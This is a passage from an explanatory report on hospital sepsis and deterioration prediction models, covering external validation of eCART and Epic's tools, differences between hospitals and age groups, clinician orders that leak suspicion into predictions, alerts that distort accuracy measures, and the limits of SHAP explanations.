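| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 5 hours |

At the moderate-risk threshold, eCART would have flagged 73,761 patients, compared with 115,301 for NEWS, and missed only 66 more of the 16,693 deteriorations. Flagging fewer patients would save a lot of staff time. The Epic Deterioration Index did worse than NEWS, which a nurse can add up on paper, so using a computer and more inputs did not by itself make a score more accurate.

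Edelson and colleagues attribute eCART's lead to its boosted trees and to inputs that describe change over time. Its most important inputs include the fastest breathing rate and the lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours, which none of the other scores uses. A patient with a permanently irregular heartbeat may have a worrying pulse on every NEWS chart, but a model that also uses trends can detect that the pulse hasn't changed.

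The median lead times depend on how many events each score missed as well as how early it warned, because Edelson and colleagues entered zero hours for every missed event. At the high-risk threshold, the Rothman Index missed more than half of the events, so its median was zero regardless of how early its successful warnings came. The Epic index's median was only one hour for much the same reason, since it caught just 54% of events.

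There are also reasons to be cautious about eCART's lead. Edelson and Churpek hold a patent on eCART and receive royalties, and Edelson has a stake in AgileMD, which sells it. The team calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards from stored data, while the Epic and Rothman scores came from live systems, where delays and broken data feeds can lower their accuracy. Clinicians could see the live scores, and if they acted in time to prevent deterioration, some correct warnings would have been counted as false alarms. eCART did lead at all seven hospitals, whether or not they sent mobile alerts. But Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS in studies at Michigan and Vanderbilt. Those studies defined deterioration differently, and Vanderbilt's definition included calls to the rapid response team.

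### Epic's tools across many studies

The 2026 meta-analysis pools outside tests of both Epic products. For the deterioration index, the average AUROC across seven studies with 542,983 patients was 0.79, close to the 0.80 that Epic had reported from three sites. For the sepsis model, the average was 0.65, and the entire confidence interval (0.61 to 0.70) was below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

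TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* includes Epic's response. A spokesperson said that the studies mostly examined first-generation models, that hospitals can tune the current sepsis model to their own patients, and that an independent test of that model at four health systems had since been published. The spokesperson added that Epic already advises customers to test and adapt its models locally.

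Epic is right about the versions, because all three sepsis studies in the pool tested ESM v1. Their average of 0.65 doesn't measure the accuracy of ESM v2. But many organisations were still using ESM v1 in 2025, so the older result is the relevant one for their patients. Nine of the 11 sepsis sites come from one study of a single hospital network. Nearly all of the variation between sites reflected real differences rather than chance, so a hospital could easily get 0.55 or 0.72 instead of 0.65.

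### Do complex models add much to NEWS?

*AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, November 2026) reported that machine learning adds almost nothing to NEWS for most hospital patients. Yesil, a doctor who writes about medical AI, was summarising an article in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The research first appeared as a preprint, *Complex models, marginal benefits*, which covers more than two million admissions to 15 Danish hospitals from 2018 to 2023.

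The Danish team's boosted-tree model predicted death within 24 hours from vital signs, blood tests, age, sex and a numerical summary of each patient's medical history. It reached an AUROC of 0.932. NEWS reached 0.902, and still reached 0.879 without blood pressure or temperature. The team also adjusted for the possibility that treatment prevented a death that a score had correctly predicted.

To find out whether the better ranking would matter in practice, the team calculated net benefit. This measure subtracts a penalty for false alarms from the true ones. If n is the number of patients and w is the lowest risk at which staff would want to act:

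net benefit = (true alarms / n) − (false alarms / n) × [w / (1 − w)]

If staff would act at a risk of 5%, the factor w / (1 − w) is about 0.053, so 19 false alarms cancel out one true alarm. In the preprint, the complex model's largest advantage over NEWS was 1.8 additional correct identifications per 10,000 patients, after subtracting this penalty for false alarms.

Yesil reports that the figure in the published version is 1.9 and also gives results by risk group. The gain was 0.9 per 10,000 for patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4 and 78.1 per 10,000 for those with a NEWS of 7 or more. The headline therefore describes this study fairly, though even in the high-risk group the gain is only about one patient in 128. Patients with a NEWS of 7 should already get an emergency assessment, so the model would mostly help a busy team decide whom to see first.

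The numbers are small partly because net benefit can never exceed the share of patients who have the event, and few patients die within any 24-hour period. A model that also predicted transfers to intensive care would have more events to find. Edelson and colleagues used that broader outcome and found that eCART could spare staff tens of thousands of alerts, so their finding and the Danish result don't contradict each other. The Danish result does show that a gain of 0.03 in AUROC can bring very little benefit on an ordinary ward.

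### Differences between hospitals

The single-network study in the meta-analysis is the clearest evidence on why the same model succeeds in one hospital and fails in another. Patrick Lyons and colleagues ran ESM v1 on more than 800,000 stays at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. At the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56, close to chance. At the other seven, where 4% to 8% did, it was between 0.60 and 0.72.

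The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is hard to distinguish from very sick patients' other illnesses. They conclude that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases. That would be a problem for large referral centres, which have the most sepsis to find. The comparison covers only nine hospitals, though, so it is hard to separate one cause from another.

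Edelson and colleagues found a similar spread between hospitals in predicting deterioration. The Epic index had an AUROC of 0.86 at one Yale hospital and 0.73 at another, which had the oldest patients and the highest death rate. There, even MEWS, the weakest score overall, did slightly better than the Epic index.

Some models have stayed accurate at hospitals other than the ones where they were built. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Duke's Sepsis Watch on 205,005 emergency department visits at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at the four sites. However, sepsis models tend to do best in emergency departments, and some of the Duke team that built the model also worked on the study. The AUPRC ranged from 0.18 to 0.25, compared with the 0.24 that Dutta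 and colleagues got for ESM v2, so most alerts could still be wrong despite the very high AUROC.

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) also found that a commercial model performed worse than its vendor had reported, in this case at two children's emergency departments. The gap appeared once the researchers accounted for the threshold and timing of alerts in real use, and they attribute it to differences in workflow, record-keeping and patients. Only about 3 in 1,000 visits involved sepsis, so even a very specific model would have produced mostly false alarms.

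### Differences between patient groups

A model can have the same AUROC in two groups and still treat them very differently, because a hospital normally applies one threshold to everyone. The Tufts results by age show this:

| Age | Share of stays with sepsis | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 0.87 | 35% | 99% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 0.86 | 59% | 91% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 0.75 | 67% | 68% |

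ESM v2 ranked patients under 34 as well as it ranked the middle age group, but it flagged only about 19 of their 54 sepsis cases. Young patients generally have lower scores, and many of those who became septic never reached a score of 25. Among patients over 69, the model wrongly flagged nearly a third of those without sepsis. This group accounted for a quarter of the stays and about 60% of the false alarms.

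A hospital could catch more cases among young patients by lowering their threshold. These patients now have very few false alarms, so some more would be acceptable. No threshold would solve the problem for older patients, because the model is worse at ranking them by risk.

The differences by sex, race and ethnicity are smaller and mostly follow how common sepsis is in each group. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients, of whom 2.1% had sepsis, and 0.88 for white patients, of whom 3.3% did. It was 0.90 for women and 0.88 for men. The labels leave out sepsis that staff never treated, so these audits can't show whether doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group.

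### Changes over time

A model can become less accurate after a hospital installs it if the patients change. Dutta and colleagues checked the accuracy of ESM v2 each week and found no decline, but their study lasted less than six months and nothing unusual happened during that time.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted ESM v1 alerts at four health systems around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, with no more than one alert per patient per day. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations.

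The percentage rose partly because healthier patients left. If the same 953 alerts had continued among fewer patients, the share would have risen to about 14%. The rest of the increase came from additional alerts, about 17 a day at each hospital, when nurses were already overstretched. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020.

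Nobody knows how many of the extra alerts were wrong, because the researchers did not measure accuracy. COVID-19 can cause organ failure, so the model may have been identifying patients who were in danger. But hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could have led staff to give antibiotics, which do not treat a virus.

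## How clinicians' own actions enter the prediction

An accuracy test usually counts an alert as correct if it comes before the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. By then a doctor may already have ordered blood cultures and antibiotics, and the model reads both orders in the record. A model can therefore do well by responding either to signs of illness that nobody has noticed or to signs that a doctor is already worried, in which case it alerts the doctor to something they already suspected.

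### Orders as evidence of suspicion

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, separate data that clinicians initiate, such as the decision to order an unusual test, from data that they don't, such as the test's result. They cite research on white blood cell counts in which patients with an abnormal count had better three-year survival, on average, than patients with a normal count from a test at an unusual time. A doctor who orders a blood count at three in the morning is probably worried about the patient.

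Worried nurses take vital signs more often, so the frequency of measurement can also reflect their concern. CONCERN's developers used this pattern deliberately, but other models can pick it up without their developers intending it.

Orders and measurement patterns are legitimate inputs because they are in the record when the software calculates the score and they help predict what happens next. They cause problems when the suspicion behind an order turns out to be wrong. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition, gets a normal result and rules the condition out. The model may still rate the patient as high-risk because of the order. The doctor, not knowing that the order raised the score, may then order more tests to find out what the software has detected.

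When nobody suspects that a patient is ill, her record has no cultures, no lactate test and only routine vital signs. A model that depends on orders will therefore tend to give her a low score, although she has the most to gain from a warning.

### The difference from data leakage

Data leakage occurs when a model's test data include information that would not have been available on the ward at the time of the prediction. Suppose a nurse draws blood for a lactate test at 05:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 06:00. If a researcher files the result under 05:00, the model receives it an hour earlier than it would in real use. Discharge codes and notes that doctors write later can leak in the same way. Researchers can prevent this by rebuilding the record as it stood at the time of each score.

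Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that this remedy does not remove encoded suspicion. A culture order placed at 23:00 is already in the record at midnight, so a vendor can truthfully say that its model has no leakage even though the model still depends on doctors having acted first. The terms are not settled, and some researchers also call this problem "label leakage".

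Yang and colleagues use an extreme case to show that a model can be accurate without being useful. In a version of their example with clock times, half of a group of patients have a disease, and a doctor orders a test for exactly those patients at one o'clock. At two o'clock, the model uses those orders to flag the same patients. The hospital records the disease at five. The model has an AUROC of 1 and a lead time of three hours, but every alert comes an hour after the doctor ordered the test.

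They also show why such a model may not transfer to another hospital. Suppose the disease again affects half of the patients, and doctors at one hospital order the test for 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. At a second hospital, the figures are 60% and 40%. A model trained on equal numbers of patients from both hospitals assigns a 75% risk to anyone with an order, but the actual risk is 90% at the first hospital and 60% at the second. The model classifies 90% of patients correctly at the first hospital, where doctors are better at spotting the disease, and 60% at the second. Doctors at both hospitals order the test for half of their patients, so comparing how often they order it would not reveal the difference.

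### How much orders alone can predict

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could do without measurements of the patient. They used billing data from 42.9 million stays of more than one day at 973 American hospitals. The data listed each patient's basic details, the type of admission and every item charged on the first calendar day, such as a chest X-ray, a blood culture or a dose of heparin. They contained no vital signs, test results or notes. The team compared its neural networks with published models that used full electronic records.

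| Outcome | AUROC, billing data | AUROC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The comparison is rough because the full-record models came from other researchers and covered 216,221 patients at two hospitals. Those models also had a full 24 hours of data, while the billing model had only half an hour for a patient who arrived at 23:30. But charges reflect the patient's condition as well as clinicians' suspicions. A charge for a drug that raises blood pressure shows that the patient's pressure had already fallen, even if the reading is missing.

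The experiment shows that a model can reach a respectable AUROC from what staff did, without any measurements of the patient's condition. It can't show which inputs the full-record models relied on, and none of the outcomes was sepsis. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose that a model should have to beat their AUROCs before it guides decisions about individual patients.

Developers had noticed the effect before. *Using Highly Detailed Administrative Data to Predict Pneumonia Mortality* describes a model whose predictive power came largely from physicians' assessments, as reflected in their orders. It warns that the model could be more or less accurate in hospitals where doctors have different habits.

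### ESM v1 before the first order

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked for the same effect in Epic's first sepsis model. In 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, they identified the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The lactate test was most often ordered first. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria, and a quarter came more than 11 hours before.

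They then calculated the model's accuracy for three cut-off times, using the highest score in a patient's stay up to each cut-off. PPV and sensitivity are for the hospital's alert threshold of 6.

| Scores included | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the first order as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

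The first row has no practical use because it counts high scores in patients who already have sepsis as successes. The fall from the second row to the third suggests that ESM v1 ranked patients no better than chance until a clinician had acted. Blood cultures mattered most, since the AUROC was 0.53 when Kamran and colleagues removed only the scores that followed a culture order, while removing only those that followed a fluid order left it at 0.61. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said in a University of Michigan news release that she suspected some of the model's inputs encoded clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally.

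Suspicion accounts for only part of the fall, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data. The median patient with sepsis had 79 orders on record when they met the criteria, but only 22 at the first sign of treatment. To separate the two effects, the team built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, basic patient details and past visits, with no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for ESM v1. Orders might therefore explain only about 0.06 of ESM v1's fall. Even that is uncertain, because a nursing score can also reflect a nurse's worry.

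The method may also have lowered the AUROC, because longer stays give more chances for a high score. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while half of the patients without it stayed for at least 86 hours. If the researchers took the highest score from the whole of those longer stays, even a useful model would have performed poorly, which could explain why the AUROC was slightly below 0.5. Even so, ESM v1 did badly, catching only one case in five before anyone had acted.

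Epic replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that several organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published benefits for patients. That doesn't answer the point about timing, but both claims could be true. An alert that only repeats a doctor's suspicion could still help if it brings a second nurse to the bedside or gets antibiotics out of the pharmacy sooner.

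### Why ESM v2 lost less

ESM v2's AUROC barely changed when Wong and colleagues moved the deadline for a correct prediction from the time a patient met the sepsis criteria to the time clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. If clinicians ordered none of these before the patient met the criteria, the deadline didn't change.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
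|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Before an antibiotic order | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Before a lactate order | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Before a culture order | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Before the first of the three | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median lead over the first order (hours) | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Rebuilding the model probably explains part of the improvement from ESM v1 to ESM v2. ESM v1 had learned to predict when clinicians would intervene, and its inputs included antibiotics, which are a strong sign that other orders will follow. ESM v2 uses a new definition of onset and is tuned locally. Wong and colleagues report that ESM v1 also performed poorly against clinician recognition in their study, so differences between hospitals don't fully explain the improvement.

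But the two studies also differ in ways that favour the newer model. Kamran and colleagues studied admitted patients, while Wong and colleagues included people who went home from the emergency department after a few hours. Including these people tends to raise the AUROC, whatever the deadline.

ESM v2 was also alerting staff during the study, while ESM v1 ran silently and so could not prompt any orders. If an alert at noon leads a doctor to order cultures at one o'clock, the software is credited with a one-hour lead over the doctor. Hospitals want alerts to prompt orders, but this lead doesn't show that the doctor would have ordered the cultures any later without the alert. Running ESM v2 silently too would have avoided this problem, but the hospitals depended on its alerts for patient care.

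The 0.47 for ESM v1 doesn't apply to ESM v2. The small loss for ESM v2 doesn't prove that it works without clues from clinicians, because its inputs still include drugs and procedures.

### What an order can't show about suspicion

The time of the first order is only a proxy for when someone first suspects sepsis. A nurse may worry for an hour before calling a doctor, and the doctor may examine the patient before ordering anything. During that time the nurse takes extra readings, which may affect the model's score. An evaluation that excludes only the scores after the first order still includes scores based on those readings. The model can therefore appear to have detected sepsis before clinicians suspected it, when it only flagged the patient before they placed an order.

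Researchers can also set the deadline for a useful alert too early. Some hospitals order a lactate test for every patient who meets a screening rule, even if no clinician suspects sepsis. If researchers treat that order as the moment clinicians recognized sepsis, they discard later alerts that could have been useful.

Yang and colleagues compare four types of proxy for a clinician's suspicion of infection. A note that mentions suspected infection is the most direct, but doctors write notes late or not at all. Test orders have clear times, but some are routine. Treatments are well defined but usually come later, after a decision. Diagnostic codes are the easiest to extract but the worst guide to timing, because hospitals may assign them after the illness is over. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing one proxy in advance, repeating the analysis with the others, and claiming only that the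 model was earlier than the chosen proxy.

### A test for early recognition

When a vendor claims that a model predicts a future event, Yang and colleagues say researchers should state the stage of care at which the score is meant to help, measure accuracy only at that stage, and trace where the main inputs come from. They propose three further tests when the vendor claims that the model recognises a change before clinicians do.

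1. Independent reviewers decide when the change first became recognisable. They see only what was in the record at each moment, and they don't know the software's scores or what happened later. The sample mixes patients who went on to have the event with patients who didn't.
2. Researchers compare the software's output with the reviewers' judgements, including how many false alerts it produces for a given amount of patient time.
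3. Researchers check whether the alert came after the change was recognisable and before the recognition proxy.

The woman recovering from bowel surgery illustrates the third test. On Monday she had a fever and low blood pressure at 21:00, and a doctor ordered cultures at 23:00. She met the Sepsis-3 criteria at 06:00 on Tuesday. Suppose the reviewers judge her record every two hours. They see nothing unusual at 19:00, but at 21:00 they agree that she is no longer recovering as expected. The change therefore became recognisable between those two times.

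| Alert | What it would count as |
|---|---|
| Monday, 18:00 | A prediction, since there was nothing yet to recognise |
| Monday, 20:00 | Undetermined |
| Monday, 22:00 | Recognition one hour before the culture order |
| Tuesday, 02:00 | An alert three hours after the culture order |

An ordinary evaluation would count all four as correct, provided that its horizon was long enough. The last one even has a lead time of four hours. Yang and colleagues split lead time into two parts to expose this:

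time from alert to event = (time from alert to recognition) + (time from recognition to event)

The Tuesday alert came four hours before the patient met the formal criteria but three hours after the doctor had acted (4 = −3 + 7). The software contributed nothing to the seven hours between the doctor's action and the patient meeting the criteria. If the researchers instead used the first dose of antibiotics at 01:00 as the proxy, an alert at midnight would count as early, although it came an hour after the cultures.

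Yang and colleagues proposed the framework but did not apply it to any model. The first test would take a lot of time, since qualified reviewers have to read the same record repeatedly without seeing later entries. It also can't completely remove the influence of clinicians' suspicion, because the reviewers may rely on readings that a nurse took out of worry. But it would be hard for a model to pass this test by copying the doctor, while a model can get a high AUROC that way.

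### Alerts that change the outcome

Once staff respond to a score, they change the outcomes that researchers later use to judge it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without the software, which flags 125 patients, including 30 of those 50. At one hospital, early treatment prevents organ failure in 12 of the 30, so they never meet the criteria for sepsis. At another, treatment prevents no organ failure, but the alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for more patients. Ten of these additional patients have a raised SOFA score for another reason, such as dehydration, and now count as sepsis cases.

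| | Nobody responds | Treatment prevents 12 cases | Alerts add 10 cases on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 50 | 38 | 60 |
| Alerts that count as correct | 30 | 18 | 40 |
| PPV | 24% | 14% | 32% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 47% | 67% |
| AUROC of the flag | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The software flags the same 125 patients in every column. It looks worst where it helped patients and best where it led only to unnecessary antibiotics. (For a yes-or-no flag, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity.)

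Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated their accuracy figures in the second way. As reassurance, they note that the share of patients with sepsis did not change noticeably after ESM v2 arrived, and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from ESM v1. But a stable share is weak evidence, because the cases that alerts prevented and the cases they added could cancel out.

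In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated the first effect with a published model and real patient records. They assumed that some flagged patients received extra treatment and that the treatment sometimes worked. The measured AUROC fell as staff acted more often and as the treatment became more effective, even though the model's predictions stayed the same.

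### Harmful policies that look accurate

A model can also keep or improve its AUROC while its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients needless radiotherapy. The centre builds a model of six-month survival, which correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. It then stops giving these patients radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

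An invented example with 100 slow-tumour patients and 100 fast-tumour patients shows the effect on accuracy. When everyone received radiotherapy, 70 of the slow-tumour patients and 50 of the fast-tumour patients survived for six months, and the model's AUROC was 0.60. Under the new policy, 70 and 30 survive, so 20 more patients die. The AUROC rises to 0.70 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

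Sepsis alerts normally lead to more treatment for high-risk patients. If staff previously gave none of these patients the treatment and it helps all of them, the analysis by van Amsterdam and colleagues implies that a successful alert will lower the AUROC, and a rise would be a warning sign. For example, if an alert prompts a doctor to give a lot of fluid to a patient with a weak heart, and the patient then needs a ventilator, the deterioration model's prediction will appear correct. The analysis rests on simple assumptions, including two types of patient and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one, so a hospital can't infer benefit or harm directly from a change in AUROC.

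Calibration is no more reliable. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay well calibrated after doctors start using it to choose treatments only if the treatments don't change or the changes don't affect the outcome. So if doctors prevent sepsis by acting on a model's predictions, the model should start to overestimate the risk.

Low scores can mislead too, because a model trained on past patients predicts risk under the care those patients received. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a low risk of death, probably because hospitals had treated such patients intensively. A doctor who sent patients with asthma home because of their low scores would have denied them that treatment.

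### Monitoring and retraining

Hospitals that monitor a model usually track its accuracy against a set limit. *SMART*, a template for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan that calls for revalidation if the AUROC falls below 0.72 or the event rate changes by more than 10%. The hospital that prevented 12 cases would meet the first condition, with an AUROC of 0.68. It would also meet the second if the 10% is a relative change, since its cases fell by 24%. Revalidation is a reasonable response to either change, but it will give the wrong result if it uses the same altered outcomes.

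Retraining on those outcomes could do more damage. Among patients like the 125 the software flagged, 24% developed sepsis before the hospital used it and 14% did afterwards. A model retrained on the new data would estimate their risk at the lower figure, and with a threshold of 20% it would stop flagging them. Staff would no longer treat these patients early, and their sepsis rate would rise again. This may already affect ESM v2 to some extent, because hospitals tuned it on historical data and had been using ESM v1 to trigger alerts before the switch.

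Adding treatment as an input to the model can make the problem worse instead of fixing it. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a heart disease model from New Zealand that includes blood pressure drugs as an input. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, it gives a five-year risk of 15% if she takes the drugs and 11% if she doesn't. The estimate is higher with the drugs because doctors prescribe them to people who already have a higher risk, for reasons the model only partly captures, not because the drugs cause heart disease. Similarly, a sepsis model with antibiotics as an input may raise a patient's score while the treatment is lowering the risk.

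Ansari and colleagues propose to estimate how many events the software prevented and add them back. The hospital needs to know how much the treatment lowers the risk and how many more patients now receive it. Suppose that staff used to treat 10% of all patients and now treat 16%, and that treatment lowers the risk by 20 percentage points in those who get it. The software's effect on the overall event rate is then:

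effect = (−0.20 × 0.16) − (−0.20 × 0.10) = −0.012

This means 12 fewer cases per 1,000 patients. The corrected figures follow from the observed ones:

corrected PPV = observed PPV − effect / share flagged = 0.144 + 0.012 / 0.125 = 0.24

corrected sensitivity = 1 − (share of all patients who had a missed event) / (observed event rate − effect) = 1 − 0.020 / 0.050 = 0.60

Both match the column in which nobody responds. In simulations the method came close to the true values, but it depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital estimated that effect at 10 points instead of 20, the corrected PPV would be 19%. The estimate has to come from patients whom doctors chose to treat, so the problem with the New Zealand drugs applies here too. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, but ESM v2 issues a new one every 15 minutes.

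The share of unflagged patients who stay free of sepsis needs no correction, provided that the software changes care only through its alerts. This share is 97.7% in all three columns of the table. If it falls, either the patients or the model's accuracy has changed. The assumption would not hold if staff relaxed when they saw a low score.

A hospital could hide the scores of some randomly chosen patients from staff and measure accuracy in that group. Ansari and colleagues object that this becomes hard to justify once staff rely on the software, because the patients without scores may get less attention. Tracking death rates avoids altered labels, but deaths also change with the season, the mix of patients and other treatments. If deaths don't fall, the model may still be accurate, but staff may be ignoring it.

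van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which chance decides which groups of caregivers can see the scores. Researchers then compare what happens to the patients of each group. They don't have to classify any alert as true or false, so prevented events can't distort the result, as long as they count deaths and not diagnoses that the alerts themselves may have prompted.

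## What an explanation of a score can show

A doctor who receives a sepsis alert may wonder whether the score rose because of the patient's lactate or because of her own order for blood cultures. Feature attribution is meant to answer this by dividing a model's output among its inputs. The usual method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), is based on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members. *Clinical XAI*, a review of 97 studies from 2019 to 2024, found that SHAP, combined with decision-tree models, was the most popular method for data from hospital records.

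### How Shapley values divide a risk

Imagine giving a model a patient's measurements one at a time and noting how much the predicted risk changes at each step. The change depends on the order, so the method goes through every possible order and averages the results. For input i, the Shapley value φ is:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the predicted risk when the model has only the inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs that put exactly the inputs in S before i. The second bracket is the change in predicted risk from adding i to S.

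Suppose a model uses only lactate and breathing rate. For one patient, the risk is 3% with neither input, 8% with lactate alone, 6% with breathing rate alone and 18% with both. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Points from lactate | Points from breathing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 8 − 3 = 5 | 18 − 8 = 10 |
| Breathing rate first | 18 − 6 = 12 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Average | 8.5 | 6.5 |

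The two averages add up to 15 points, which is the difference between this patient's risk of 18% and the baseline of 3%. Alone, the inputs would add only 5 and 3 points. The other 7 points come from their combination, and the method splits them equally between the two inputs.

The 66 features of ESM v2 can form about 74 billion billion sets, so software has to sample them or use mathematical shortcuts that work for decision trees. The result is usually a bar chart. In *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis*, for example, a model gave an intensive care patient an 84% risk of death. SHAP attributed 31 of those percentage points to the patient's high ratio of C-reactive protein to albumin. A doctor could check that ratio against the laboratory report.

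The chart shows how the model reached its number, but not what is wrong with the patient. Lactate can rise because of sepsis, a seizure, liver failure or some asthma drugs, and the 8.5 points would be the same in each case. The chart also doesn't show which treatment would help. *A machine-learning-derived online prediction model based on inflammatory and nutritional composite indicators* cautions that SHAP values describe contributions to a prediction and are not evidence of causes. In *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction*, one of the main predictors of death was the device that delivered the patient's oxygen. Staff give more powerful devices to sicker patients, so taking the device away would not make those patients safer.

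Researchers can also read too much into these charts. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Sepsis Outcome Prediction*, Muşat, Bunea and colleagues (2026) trained models on 12,286 hospital stays in Bucharest. SHAP ranked a low share of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, among the top predictors of death, and the researchers call it an underused marker. But they averaged each laboratory result over the whole stay, so the figures for patients who died include their last days. The ranking may describe the model correctly without showing that a low share on the first day is a useful warning.

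### Correlated inputs and the choice of baseline

To calculate a risk from only some of the inputs, the software has to fill in the others, and the result depends on how it fills them in. Suppose a formula uses only lactate and ignores breathing rate. Its average prediction is 3%, and its prediction for this patient is 18%. Patients who breathe fast tend to have higher lactate, so the formula's average prediction for them is 8%.

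| How the software fills in a missing lactate | Points for lactate | Points for breathing rate |
|---|---|---|
| With values from patients who breathe equally fast (conditional) | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| With values from all patients (interventional) | 15 | 0 |

The conditional method gives breathing rate 2.5 points even though the formula never uses it. The interventional method avoids this error, but it can combine readings that no patient could have, such as a systolic blood pressure of 80 with a mean pressure of 95. The training data contained no such patient, so the model's prediction may be meaningless, but it still counts towards the average.

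Correlated inputs can also change the ranking. If a model has three features based on breathing rate, each might get 2 points while a single lactate feature gets 4. The screen would then list lactate first, although the breathing-rate features contributed 6 points in total. Developers can avoid this by grouping related features.

The baseline is also a choice. The 3% in the first example is the average for all patients. Suppose a hospital instead compares the patient with others who breathe as fast as she does, whose average risk is 6%. Breathing rate now gets no points, because it doesn't set her apart, and lactate gets 12. The explanation has changed, although the patient, the model and the 18% risk are the same. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of AI treatment advice for sepsis, warns that the choice of technique can significantly affect the conclusions people draw from such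 charts.

### What hospital software displays

Bayesian Health, which sells TREWS, shows clinical factors with its "Sepsis Risk High" flag. The FDA summary describes them as "potentially contributing" to the flag but does not specify how the software selects them. Epic's users can hover over the sepsis score to see its inputs. The dashboard for CONCERN, the model based on nurses' record-keeping, shows the inputs behind a patient's colour, a plot of the patient's predictions over the whole stay, and where the patient's score falls among all of the model's scores.

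These displays can help a doctor decide whether to dismiss an alert. If the main factor is a pulse of 170 and the patient's pulse is 70, the 170 is probably a typing error. If the main factor is a blood culture order, the alert may only reflect the doctor's own suspicion. But a short list of factors won't show a wrong reading that falls just below the cut-off for display.

Showing people a model's inputs can also change what they record. Schwartz and colleagues found that some nurses had changed how they documented patients, or said they would, to bring the CONCERN score closer to their own view. The developers had trained the model on records from nurses who were not trying to influence a score, so these changes could make the model less accurate.

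Studies of research models report explanations more often than they show that the explanations help. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of sepsis models for intensive care, found 64 studies that reported an explanation. Most explained the model's general behaviour instead of an individual patient's result, and few showed how an explanation would change what a clinician did.

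### Other things a screen could show

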